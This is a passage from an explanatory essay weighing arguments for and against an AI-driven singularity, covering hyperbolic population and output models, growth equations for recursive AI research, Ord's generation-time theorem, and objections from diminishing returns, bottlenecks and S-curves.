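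The more serious problem is that AI has since advanced without copying brains. Nothing about training a system on text and images implies that it will match people at every task at about the same time. Anyone defending the plateau without emulation needs another argument, such as Chace's view that common sense is the only thing protecting most remaining jobs.

### The same history as a single curve

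Other researchers think the long record shows one continuous acceleration. They fit it with a hyperbola, a super-exponential curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date. The best-known example is the population formula that Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published in *Science* in 1960. As Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, describes it, they fitted their curve to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. With t as the date in years, their result was

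N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

The exponent is so close to 1 that population is almost exactly a constant divided by the time remaining until Friday, 13 November 2026. On this curve, population doubles whenever the remaining time halves, and becomes infinite on that date. Roodman takes the choice of date as a joke, but the authors meant the curve as a serious description of the past. They argued that people, unlike fruit flies in a bottle, can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at overcoming the limits on its own growth.

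Setting the formula against rounded United Nations estimates shows how well it did, and for how long:

| Start of year | Formula | Actual population | Annual growth the formula requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.0 billion | 1.9% |
| 1994 | 5.6 billion | 5.6 billion | 3.0% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.8 billion | 14.4% |

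For over thirty years population matched or exceeded the curve. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published an article in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". By then the mechanism behind the curve had already failed. Population growth had peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and then declined, while the formula required a rising rate. The total had started with a lead, so it took another quarter of a century to fall behind and did not show the change until then.

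Growth slowed because people had fewer children. World fertility fell from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to Roodman (2020) in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. One leading explanation is that better technology increased the demand for skilled workers, so parents had fewer children and spent more on educating each one. A web article, *End of the world in 2026?*, instead blames the formula's lack of a resource limit. Such a limit would certainly have stopped the curve eventually, but scarcity is a poor explanation for the slowdown, because families became smaller while living standards in most of the world were rising.

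The same article shows that the data only loosely constrain the date at which the curve reaches infinity, since moving that date to around 2100 and adjusting the exponent also gives a reasonably good fit.

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, supplied the economic theory. Any number of people can use the same idea, so a larger population, with more people to think of ideas, should advance technology faster. For most of history, technology also limited how many people the land could feed, so better technology led to more people, who produced more ideas. If both assumptions hold, the growth rate of population should be proportional to its size, and Kremer found that over most of history it roughly was. He also compared societies that had no contact with one another and found faster technological change and population growth where the initial population was larger.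 This comparison is better evidence than the population curve alone because it tests the mechanism in several separate places.

Once higher incomes no longer led parents to have more children, the feedback loop stopped working for population. It could still work for output, so Roodman fitted a hyperbolic model to world output since 10,000 BC, with random shocks to represent events such as the Black Death. He estimates that a doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by a little under half, less than the doubling that Kremer's theory implies for population. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reaches a similar figure from De Long's data. In Roodman's model, even this weaker effect takes output to infinity in a finite time, with a median date of 2047, give or take sixteen years.

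He concludes that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth make it look, and that it could explode, collapse or do some of both, though he does not expect infinite output.

### Which reading fits better

When Hanson compared the two readings, the best hyperbola had an average error of 10 per cent and went to infinity in 2004, while both of his own models had errors below 2 per cent. But his models were bound to follow the 54 data points more closely, because they have eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has two or three.

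Roodman's test is fairer, and its results count against his own model. For each date, he fitted the model to the earlier data only and checked where the actual figure fell in the range of predictions. A good model should miss in both directions, with no pattern. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of predictions, and the four figures since 1990 were all low. The nineteenth century looks like a break with the past, as Hanson says, and recent growth has been slower and steadier than a hyperbolic model predicts.

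If economic history follows a single hyperbola, the growth rate should be rising now, whereas on Hanson's account it should stay steady until the next jump. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* reports that the rate has been roughly constant since 1900, which counts against the single curve but not against separate modes. The steady rate doesn't show that another jump is coming, because growth would look the same if the economy had already entered its last mode.

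A third possibility is that neither pattern is real. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, by the researcher Ben Garfinkel, reviews the case for hyperbolic growth. In the discussion beneath it, Garfinkel said that if the hyperbola is wrong, he thinks earlier growth was most likely a mess with a rough upper limit in each era. Growth may also have slowed within each era until a breakthrough revived it, which would make the modes a series of S-curves. Roodman replied that accelerations may well come in episodes, but that no one has found a simple theory that produces them.

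### How much the early figures can bear

The data may not be good enough to settle any of this. Ancient China and Rome took censuses, but for most places and periods historians have to infer population from fragmentary evidence. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose atlas supplies many of the standard figures, wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Hanson had even less evidence for his hunting era. After discarding some forty-year-old speculations, he had two estimates for the whole period before 10,000 BC. Genetic evidence suggested about ten thousand people two million years ago, and a 1984 estimate gave about half a million at a date Hanson set at 750,000 BC. The geneticists had said only that they could not rule out exponential growth over the period.

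The output figures add little evidence independent of the population figures. De Long calculated early output from population, using an assumed link between population growth and income per head. Roodman's series starts in 10,000 BC with a population of 4 million multiplied by $400 per person, an estimate of bare subsistence. So a curve that fits population before about 1800 will almost automatically fit output as well. Different authors' population figures tend to agree, but De Long warns that this doesn't make them correct.

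In De Long's summary of Kremer's series, the population growth rate fell by nearly two thirds during a period when, under Kremer's theory, it should have risen. Population grew from 50 million to 170 million in the last thousand years BC, or about 0.12 per cent a year, but reached only 265 million over the next thousand years, or about 0.04 per cent a year. Plague and the fall of empires might explain the slowdown, or the early numbers might be wrong. The strong acceleration after 1500 is much better documented, but most of it happened during the single transition to industry.

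### What two transitions can support

Even with perfect data, Hanson would have only two jumps to extrapolate from. He treats their sizes as typical and expects the next to fall in the same range. But the second jump was about a quarter the size of the first, and one could just as reasonably expect the next to shrink by the same proportion. Growth would then become roughly fifteen times as fast, and the economy would double every year instead of every few weeks as Hanson predicts. Two jumps are too few to establish which pattern is right, or whether there is one. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, considers Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess but sees no strong reason why growth modes should follow a regular sequence.

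Hanson is more cautious than his most quoted numbers would lead readers to think. In the December 2000 version of his paper, he claims only that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century. He allows that the economy may be approaching fundamental limits, in which case no faster mode is possible. He also says that "we would be fools" to confidently expect every pattern to continue, but that it would be foolish to ignore the patterns too. The magazine article opens by saying he expects a discontinuity more dramatic than farming or industry, which Hanson later called a bit too bold. The last draft he sent the editors said that such a change "may" come and would be "just as dramatic".

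In Hanson's account, a new growth mode should be visible early, as a small, fast-growing part of the economy, long before it affects the total. The number of scientific journals, for example, was doubling about every 15 years from around 1750, when the world economy still took about a century to double. A sector that doubles every year adds only one percentage point to overall growth when it makes up 1 per cent of the economy. A little over three years later, it makes up about 10 per cent and adds ten points. Hanson warns that fast-growing sectors are common and that nearly all of them slow down as they run up against the size of the rest of the economy. A boom in AI spending would therefore mark a new mode only if the AI sector kept up its pace as it became a large part of world output, which would require machines to replace the human labour that has held back every earlier boom.

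## The case that feedback, not steady growth, makes a singularity

Hanson's next growth mode needs only machines that do most mental work about as well as people. The older argument from feedback, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), starts with an "ultraintelligent" machine, which does all mental work better than any person. Good argued that because designing machines is itself mental work, this machine could design better machines than any person could, and those machines could design better ones still. He thought this would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind, so the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

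Good's argument shows how the process could start but not that it would keep going. Each improvement might be so much harder to find than the last that the extra intelligence can't make up for it. The philosopher David Chalmers calls the missing premise the proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in a system's intelligence must produce an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) quotes Chalmers on this and treats the premise as a question about returns on investment, namely how much extra thinking power an AI would gain by using its thinking power to improve itself.

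Yudkowsky argues that the returns could be high because an AI could run on more hardware and rewrite its own algorithms. Farming, science and computers all made people more productive, but nobody could use those gains to enlarge their brain or speed up their neurons. He adds that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had taken to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains did not become drastically harder to evolve. He admits that this version of the argument is heavily oversimplified. The evidence is also indirect, since natural selection and engineering produce improvements in very different ways.

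### The growth equation

Economists and AI forecasters usually reduce the question to one number. If A is the capability of AI and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, then

dA/dt = kA^r.

The constant k sets the pace, and r measures how strongly today's capability speeds up further improvement. If r is 0, capability rises by the same amount every year. If r is between 0 and 1, capability grows faster than linearly but slower than exponentially. If r is 1, growth is exponential, and if r is above 1, capability reaches infinity at a finite date.

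Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year. For any r other than 1, the solution is

A(t) = [1 + (1 − r)t]^(1/(1 − r)).

Small differences in r then produce very different results within four years:

| Years elapsed | r = 0.75 | r = 1 | r = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 7.4 | 16 |
| 3 | 9.4 | 20 | 256 |
| 3.9 | 15 | 49 | 2.6 million |
| 4 | 16 | 55 | infinite |

With r at 1.25, the term in square brackets reaches zero after four years, and raising it to the power of −4 gives infinity. Yet after the first year the fastest curve is only about 30 per cent ahead of the slowest. Anyone measuring r early on, with imprecise data and no agreed scale for capability, could easily put it on the wrong side of 1.

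In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) agrees with Sandberg that such a model can be useful even though something will stop the real process before it reaches infinity.

### What a steady exponential lacks

In the middle column, where r is 1, capability doubles about every eight months throughout, so the fourth year differs from the first only in scale. Steady exponential growth contains no explosion, so Good's followers conclude that Kurzweil and Chace have named the wrong cause. They think a singularity requires r to be above 1.

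Kurzweil's first model includes feedback, but its knowledge grows in proportion to itself, which makes r exactly 1. Each improvement then helps just enough to keep the percentage growth rate constant. Economists call this a knife-edge case, because growth is slower than exponential if r is slightly below 1 and explosive if r is slightly above it. To make the percentage growth rate rise, Kurzweil had to add spending that grows exponentially for reasons outside the feedback loop.

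This criticism weakens Chace's economic singularity much less than the technological singularity. The economic singularity requires only that machines become cheaper and better than workers, which can still happen if they improve at a steady pace. But Kurzweil and Chace both expect the technological singularity to bring changes that people cannot follow. If capability doubled every two years, people would have about two decades to watch machines go from matching the best human minds to being a thousand times more capable. Vinge expected faster progress when he wrote that superhuman minds would create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale".

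### Where r comes from

The economist Charles Jones published the standard model of research in 1995. If L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is, technology A improves at the rate

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1 − β).

The exponent λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate work and get in each other's way. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Each time technology doubles, the percentage growth rate from the same number of researchers falls by a factor of 2^β.

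In this model, growth is slower than exponential if the number of researchers is fixed. Jones attributed the steady growth of the past to exponential growth in the number of researchers. A long straight line on a logarithmic chart may therefore depend on growth in the number of researchers, which cannot continue forever.

AI could supply the researchers instead. Suppose AI systems can do research as well as people, and let A stand for their efficiency, meaning the amount of research a given quantity of computing power can do. With computing power C, the effective number of researchers is C times A. Putting that in place of L gives

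dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1 + λ − β),

so r = 1 + λ − β. Growth explodes if λ is larger than β, even when no one adds a single chip. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, for example, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by about 15 per cent. If the two values are swapped, each doubling lowers it by about 13 per cent.

*How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, states the condition more simply. When the research effort going into AI algorithms doubles and the number of chips stays the same, the algorithms must at least double in quality. If they do, the digital research workforce can double again, and the process continues until it meets some other limit.

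Ord points out that this model describes an explosion in efficiency. The number of AI researchers multiplies, but none of them becomes more intelligent. He regards this as a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent. The model still differs considerably from Good's argument, in which each machine is a better designer than its predecessor.

### A singularity within six years

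*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models how AI research interacts with the rest of the economy. In the model, progress in one field of research makes other fields more productive. For example, better software might help engineers design chips, and better chips would let the software do more. Higher economic output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

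In a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, the economists assume that software research is fully automated, along with 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. Growth then reaches a mathematical singularity within six years. Because 5 per cent is a small share, the result suggests that an explosion could happen before robots take over the economy. The economists also find that bottlenecks do not prevent the explosion, provided that machines take over the remaining tasks fast enough.

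The simulation assumes that software research is fully automated, so it does not forecast a singularity six years from now. AI companies have so far given only part of this work to their models. Fitting the simulation to recent trends is also risky, because people did most of the research in those years, and the relationship between effort and progress may be different when machines do it.

Other feedback loops may be stronger than the one in software. In *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, Forethought, an Oxford research institute where Davidson works, gives better algorithms about a 50 per cent chance of sustaining acceleration by themselves, better chip technology about 65 per cent and greater chip production about 80 per cent. These are judgements supported only by qualitative arguments. There is some evidence for the chip technology figure. According to 80,000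 Hours, investment in semiconductors grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2011, while the computing power of a chip grew a millionfold, so about four doublings of investment produced about twenty doublings of power. But chip factories take years to build, so a hardware feedback loop would run more slowly than a software one.

In March 2025 Davidson estimated that automating AI research would most likely compress three years of progress into one, and might compress as many as ten. Efficiency has recently been improving about threefold a year, so three years of that would turn 10 million digital workers into about 270 million. That would be an enormous change, but constraints would end the burst, so growth would not follow the curve that goes to infinity.

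### More copies or better researchers

In the model behind these results, quantity is a perfect substitute for quality. If an AI system does a hundredth as much research as a leading scientist, a hundred copies of it do as much as that scientist. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) finds this implausible because it would mean that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

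He therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is the amount of research that a unit of computing power produces on those tasks. Neither can replace the other:

- If only efficiency improves, AI systems finish their own tasks almost instantly and then wait for people to do the rest. The human tasks become the bottleneck.
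- If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more and more tasks. The population of digital researchers never grows, and ideas keep getting harder to find.

With a fixed number of chips and people, a software explosion requires both kinds of progress to advance faster than ideas get harder to find. Tadepalli measures each by its returns, the number of doublings each time the total research done so far doubles, and both returns must be above 1. This is the same threshold as before, because the return on efficiency in the simpler model is λ divided by β.

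His central estimate for efficiency is 1.07. He gets it by comparing the growth of efficiency, about 2.5-fold a year, with the growth in the number of researchers at leading AI companies, about 2.4-fold a year. The estimate is barely above 1, and its 95 per cent range runs from 0.45 to 2.52. For capability, he starts from the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete half the time. He estimates how much of its growth is due to better software, and then how much research work consists of tasks too long for today's systems. This gives a return of 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22.

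Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, varying his inputs across their ranges of uncertainty, and an explosion occurred in 49 per cent of them. He warns against reading this as a probability, because the data are too noisy and come from a period when people did most of the work of AI development. His finding that efficiency has a lower return than the other kind of progress is more reliable, since it held in 80 per cent of the simulations. Of all his inputs, the speed of efficiency progress matters most. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of values for it exploded, compared with 85 per cent of those with the fastest fifth.

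Other published estimates of the return on software research also fall on both sides of 1. Tadepalli's list includes Erdil and colleagues' estimate of 0.83 for computer chess and Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.89 for language models. A return of 0.83 would mean that growth gradually slows down, while 1.89 would mean a singularity. The evidence so far shows that an explosion is possible, but not whether one would happen.

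His capability estimate also greatly simplifies research by ranking tasks by length alone, so a system that can do one ten-hour task is assumed to be able to do every ten-hour task. But a system might write software for days without help and still be poor at choosing which experiment to run. The model also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for training and experiments, and a shortage could hold up progress however many digital researchers there were.

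### More researchers than the work can use

All these models keep λ constant, which becomes a problem when the number of researchers explodes. With a constant λ, doubling the workforce always speeds up progress by the same proportion, whether it doubles from a thousand to two thousand or from a billion to two billion. Enough researchers could then double a factory's productivity in ten minutes. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that no number of engineers with today's tools could do that. They would have to find, implement and test improvements, probably several times over, and some of those steps can't start until earlier ones are finished.

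Trammell, who heads economics at the research group Epoch AI, thinks AI research has the same limits. Parts of a training run must wait for earlier calculations, and a million digital researchers are useful only if they can divide up the work, avoid repeating one another and learn from each other's results. He calls the tools for this "parallelization technology" and proposes that progress depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the tools.

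If the tools improve as fast as the research workforce grows, the standard results still hold. If they improve somewhat more slowly, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely. An estimate of returns such as Tadepalli's does not determine which of these outcomes follows. A return below 1 can rule out an explosion, but a return above 1 is no longer enough to predict one.

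Trammell still expects automation to produce a technological explosion. Digital researchers can start from identical knowledge and share everything they find, so he thinks they may be much easier to coordinate than people. Almost no one has studied how much easier. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for the same length of time, to see at what size adding more agents stops helping.

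### Improvement comes in rounds

Ord's objection applies even if researchers can work together perfectly. The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, with every tiny gain immediately helping to produce the next. In practice, improvement comes in rounds, because an AI system helps design its successor, but the company must train that successor before it can start work on the next one. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time.

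Suppose r = 2. In the continuous equation, with A starting at 1 and k at 1 per year, capability becomes infinite after one year. If improvement instead comes in yearly rounds, each adding the square of the current capability, then capability after each round is 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. This is far faster than exponential growth, but capability never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

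A singularity requires the rounds to become shorter. *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff (1985), was among the first studies of how this might happen. In Ord's account of Solomonoff's model, machines take over the research that doubles computing speed. Once they have doubled it, they think twice as fast and need half as long for the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, which adds up to four years. To fit within those four years, later rounds would have to last a day, then a second, then a billionth of a second. Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds can become arbitrarily short, because people or machines still have to carry out each step in the physical world.

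If no round can take less than three months, the series follows Solomonoff's original for its first four rounds and then changes character. Every later round takes three months and doubles the speed:

| Years elapsed | Solomonoff's series | Three-month minimum | Steady two-year doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 | 3.7 |
| 4 | infinite | 32 | 4 |
| 6 | | 8,192 | 8 |
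| 10 | | 537 million | 32 |

Speed now grows exponentially, by a factor of sixteen every year, without reaching a singularity. The minimum time per round greatly affects the result. If no round could take less than a year, speed after ten years would be 512 times the starting level instead of 537 million times.

Ord proves a general version of this result, which he calls the Singularity Theorem. When improvement comes in rounds, capability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

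1. The generation times add up to a finite total.
2. The gains from all the rounds add up to infinity.

If generation times shrink too slowly, there is no singularity, however much each round achieves. For example, rounds of one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on add up to an infinite total, although the first million take only about fourteen years. The second condition is much easier to meet, because capability could rise by the same small amount each round, or even by slowly diminishing amounts, and still eventually pass every finite level.

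Generation time also matters when growth stays finite, as Yudkowsky's example of the first nuclear reactor shows. In Enrico Fermi's uranium pile in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons emerged late. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had reached 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, more than a thousand times faster with the same gain per round.

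A rising growth rate is therefore weak evidence that a mathematical singularity is coming. Ord shows that if some measure of AI grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next, 30 per cent the month after, and so on indefinitely, it would still be finite at every date, although many forecasters would see those first months as the start of a curve heading for infinity. He suggests that governments might ask the leading AI companies to report how long their rounds of training take, since this would show how much room is left for acceleration.

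Ord's objection removes the infinity from Davidson and colleagues' six-year result but leaves most of the danger. He says a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year, even if the shape of the curve didn't change. The objection has more effect on how long the acceleration can last. Some rounds of improvement take seconds, as when an AI system rewrites the software that surrounds it, but there is soon nothing left to improve this way. Designing a better way to train models takes months, and replacing today's method of printing chips could take decades. Growth stops accelerating once AI has made the important rounds as short as they can be.

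Ord thinks the most plausible course begins with exponential growth at the speed of human research. Growth then accelerates as AI takes over more of the work and each round of improvement takes less time. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much faster rate, provided that each round still improves capability by about the same percentage. This closely resembles one of Hanson's jumps between growth modes. Feedback causes the jump, and growth is exponential before and after it. Ord expects the faster growth to level off as capability approaches a ceiling. The laws of physics might set that ceiling, but the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data could set it far lower.

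## The case against: diminishing returns and curves that level off

Ord expects a temporary burst of acceleration, but Thorstad doubts that growth would accelerate for long. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and disputes only that they would then quickly become many times more intelligent than people. Some advocates imagine a machine a hundred to a thousand times above the human level. Chalmers imagines one as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. Thorstad calls this an extraordinary claim that needs equally extraordinary evidence.

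### Harder ideas and slow steps

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond that is never restocked, where the fish near the surface are easy to catch and later ones take longer and longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to fewer than one. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Keeping Moore's law going took about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. An AI researcher might remember more than a human one, but it would still find later discoveries harder to make.

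Diminishing returns don't rule out an explosion, however. In Jones's model, β measures them, and growth still explodes if λ is larger than β. 80,000 Hours even cites the same eighteenfold rise in the chip industry's effort as evidence of a high return. Jaime Sevilla, of Epoch AI, made a similar objection in the discussion beneath Harris's *Summary* (2024) of Thorstad's paper. Thorstad agreed that diminishing returns were not decisive and said he had listed them as one of five reasons for doubt.

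Bottlenecks are another of the five. If nine tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole process is only ten times faster. In general, if a share s of the work can't be sped up, the largest overall speedup is 1/s. Thorstad expects bottlenecks in hardware, where someone has to mine the materials, build the factories and supply the energy. He also expects them in software if today's algorithms are already close to the best possible.

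How much this matters depends on whether s stays fixed. A reader of Harris objected that the inputs to AI progress can partly replace one another. A company short of data can look for algorithms that need less, or use computing power to generate more. In the model by Davidson and colleagues, fast enough automation also overcomes bottlenecks. Even a tenfold speed-up, the limit in Thorstad's example, would be an enormous change.

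Physical limits also slow progress. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing more of them together produces more heat, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Thorstad argues that engineers need time to get round each limit, and that growth slows while they do. He doesn't say at what level of intelligence such limits would stop AI from improving.

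### What more computing power has bought

Thorstad's last reason concerns the link between hardware and intelligence. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had risen in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which few people would believe. If intelligence rises much more slowly than hardware, then even exponential growth in intelligence would need super-exponential growth in hardware.

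His main evidence comes from Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, who collected records of computing power and performance in five fields. In each field, ten times as much computing power went with a roughly fixed gain in performance:

| Field | How they measured performance | Gain from ten times the computing power | Share of variation explained |
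|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating, based on results against people and, from 2006, against other programs | 242 points | 88% |
| Go | Elo rating, inferred from opponents' ranks and the handicaps they gave or received | 246 points | 49% |
| Weather | Average error of US temperature forecasts three days ahead | a third of a degree Fahrenheit less error | 94% |
| Protein folding | Match between predicted and real structures, from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 87% |
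| Oil exploration | Success rate of BP's exploratory offshore wells, after allowing for easy sites running out | 43 percentage points | 85% |

So exponential growth in computing power produced roughly linear gains, though the evidence is uneven. The protein result comes from only five programs, because hardly any of the 200 or so papers Thompson and colleagues checked reported how much computing power they used. For oil, they planned to study four companies but trusted the data from only one.

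They also tried a power law, in which ten times the computing power multiplies performance by a fixed factor instead of adding a fixed amount. It fitted slightly worse for chess, weather and oil, about equally well for protein folding, and better for Go, though the two kinds of fit aren't strictly comparable. Under a power law, exponential growth in computing power does produce exponential growth in performance, but very slowly. The exponent for chess was 0.05, so doubling a program's rating would take twenty doublings of computing power.

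In three of the fields, the measure rules out lasting exponential growth. A forecast error can't fall below zero, a protein score can't exceed 100, and an oil company's drilling success rate can't exceed 100%. Elo ratings have no upper limit, but equal gaps between them represent equal odds of winning, which may not reflect equal differences in skill.

Linear gains were also enough for chess programs to surpass human players. The programs improved by about 38 points a year from 1957, and by 2021 the best one was 665 points above the highest rating any person has held. The study is therefore much stronger evidence against an explosion than against Chace's economic singularity.

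A critic in the forum discussion *rebooting the singularity* extended the argument to automated research, arguing that giving ChatGPT twice as long to think doesn't make its answer twice as good. The discussion concerned a paper that Davidson wrote with a philosopher, who replied that a company with twice the computing power could run twice as many AI researchers on different problems. If the company could duplicate Ava, its most talented engineer, every copy would be as good as she is, whereas each new hire would tend to be a little worse than the last. The critic answered that a firm staffed entirely by copies of Ava would have all her blind spots.

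### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

Chalmers supports his proportionality thesis with one example. He wrote that a small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a large difference in what they designed, since Turing came up with a computer and the average person with nothing of importance.

Thorstad replies that this shows only what happened at one favourable moment, before anyone had made the easy discoveries, whereas an intelligence explosion requires the thesis to hold through many generations of machines. He adds that the example confuses intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but designed no computers.

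If the thesis fails, the total improvement may be small. In Chalmers's own example, a 10 per cent gain in intelligence leads to a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. However many generations follow, the total gain stays below 22 per cent.

The best reply to Thorstad comes from an earlier paper, Chalmers's *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012). Chalmers admits that he has no knockdown argument and calls the proportionality thesis the key issue. But he points out that speed and numbers might be enough even if AI were already close to the best possible design. He imagines a system that does in one second what the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, did with hundreds of geniuses in five years. No single part of it would need to be cleverer than a person, yet it would be far beyond us in practice. This argument replaces Good's chain of ever better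 designers with faster and more numerous ones. The point about Turing doesn't refute it, but the designers would still need enough hardware to run on and some way to work together.

Thorstad also examines a more detailed argument from *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom writes the speed of improvement as

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance,

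where optimisation power is the design effort going into AI and recalcitrance is how hard AI is to improve. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence, I, and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. To get an explosion, Bostrom lets recalcitrance fall as 1/I. The rate is then proportional to I², which is the growth equation with r equal to 2.

Bostrom's argument rests on the claim that computers had doubled in capacity every eighteen months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad answers that the effort had grown enormously, and that the doubling was in hardware capacity, which is not the same as intelligence. Past data therefore suggest that recalcitrance has been rising, in which case Bostrom's model may not produce even exponential growth. This objection seems right about the history, but it leaves open what r will be once machines do the research. Tadepalli and others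 have since tried to estimate this directly.

### One S-curve or a series of them

Modis thinks that what looks like exponential growth is always the early part of an S-curve. The mathematics explains why the two are so hard to tell apart. On the standard S-curve, with a ceiling M, the percentage growth rate is

k(1 − X/M).

When X is at 1 per cent of the ceiling, the growth rate is still 99 per cent of what it was at the start. It is 90 per cent when X reaches 10 per cent of the ceiling, and it doesn't fall to half until X is halfway up. Someone with imprecise data could easily miss the slowdown until the curve was about three doublings from its limit. The same difficulty affects S-curves that forecasters fit to recent AI results.

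Modis fitted an S-curve to his 28 milestones of cosmic and human history and concluded that the pace of change had peaked around the end of the twentieth century. But people chose those milestones with hindsight, so they are no better evidence for a peak than for Kurzweil's acceleration.

Kurzweil replies that a new technology starts its own S-curve whenever an old one levels off. He accepts that he has to show this in each case, and wrote in Washington Monthly that a forecaster may extend a straight line on a logarithmic chart only after checking that the technology behind it will not level off. So the disagreement is about whether successors will arrive in time. Modis's argument also doesn't establish how high the ceiling is, since growth that levelled off at a thousand times the human level would still follow an S-curve.

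### Why a singularity always seems near

Kelly objects to treating the shape of the curve as a sign that a singularity is close. The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* starts from Kurzweil's chart of the shrinking gaps between major events, which stopped about thirty years before the present. When Drum extended the line to the present, the singularity appeared to be happening now. Kelly imagines Benjamin Franklin drawing the same chart in 1800 and finding the singularity due that year. Someone drawing it in 3006 would find it due then. Kelly calls the singularity a "traveling mirage" that moves with the observer.

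Kurzweil replied that Drum should not have extended the chart, because its time axis is logarithmic. Such an axis counts years before the present, so it can't show future dates, and any line on it must end at whatever date the author chooses as the present. An exponential on an ordinary time axis doesn't single out any date. Kelly is therefore right that the curve can't show that a singularity is near, but it can't show that one is far away either.

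A date for a singularity has to come from comparing the curve with what people can do and what they charge for it. Suppose a machine costs $640 to do work that a person does in an hour for $20, and its cost halves every two years. The cost falls to $20 after five halvings, or ten years. Rescaling the chart or extending it by a century doesn't change that date, because the $20 comes from the labour market. A person in 1800 could have made the same comparison and seen that no machine was close to doing a clerk's job.

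Kelly has since come to agree with part of this. In a comment on a reprint of his essay, a reader argued that a phase transition is a change in the rules, which can happen suddenly even while the underlying quantity grows smoothly. Kelly agreed, admitted he had confused that kind of singularity with an intelligence explosion, and wrote that "we could have a phase transition any day now".

In his original essay, he also argued that people living through such a change would not notice it, just as no one noticed when their ancestors began to speak. The wage example does not answer this objection. Wages and skills differ from job to job, so machines could pass thousands of separate thresholds over many decades while life still seemed ordinary. Chace's avalanche, by contrast, requires a change so abrupt that everyone would notice it.

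### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI may keep improving quickly, but argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that its effects on society will still be slow because they depend on adoption. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start to use them, and organisations then rearrange their work around them. Rapid invention does little to speed up the later stages.

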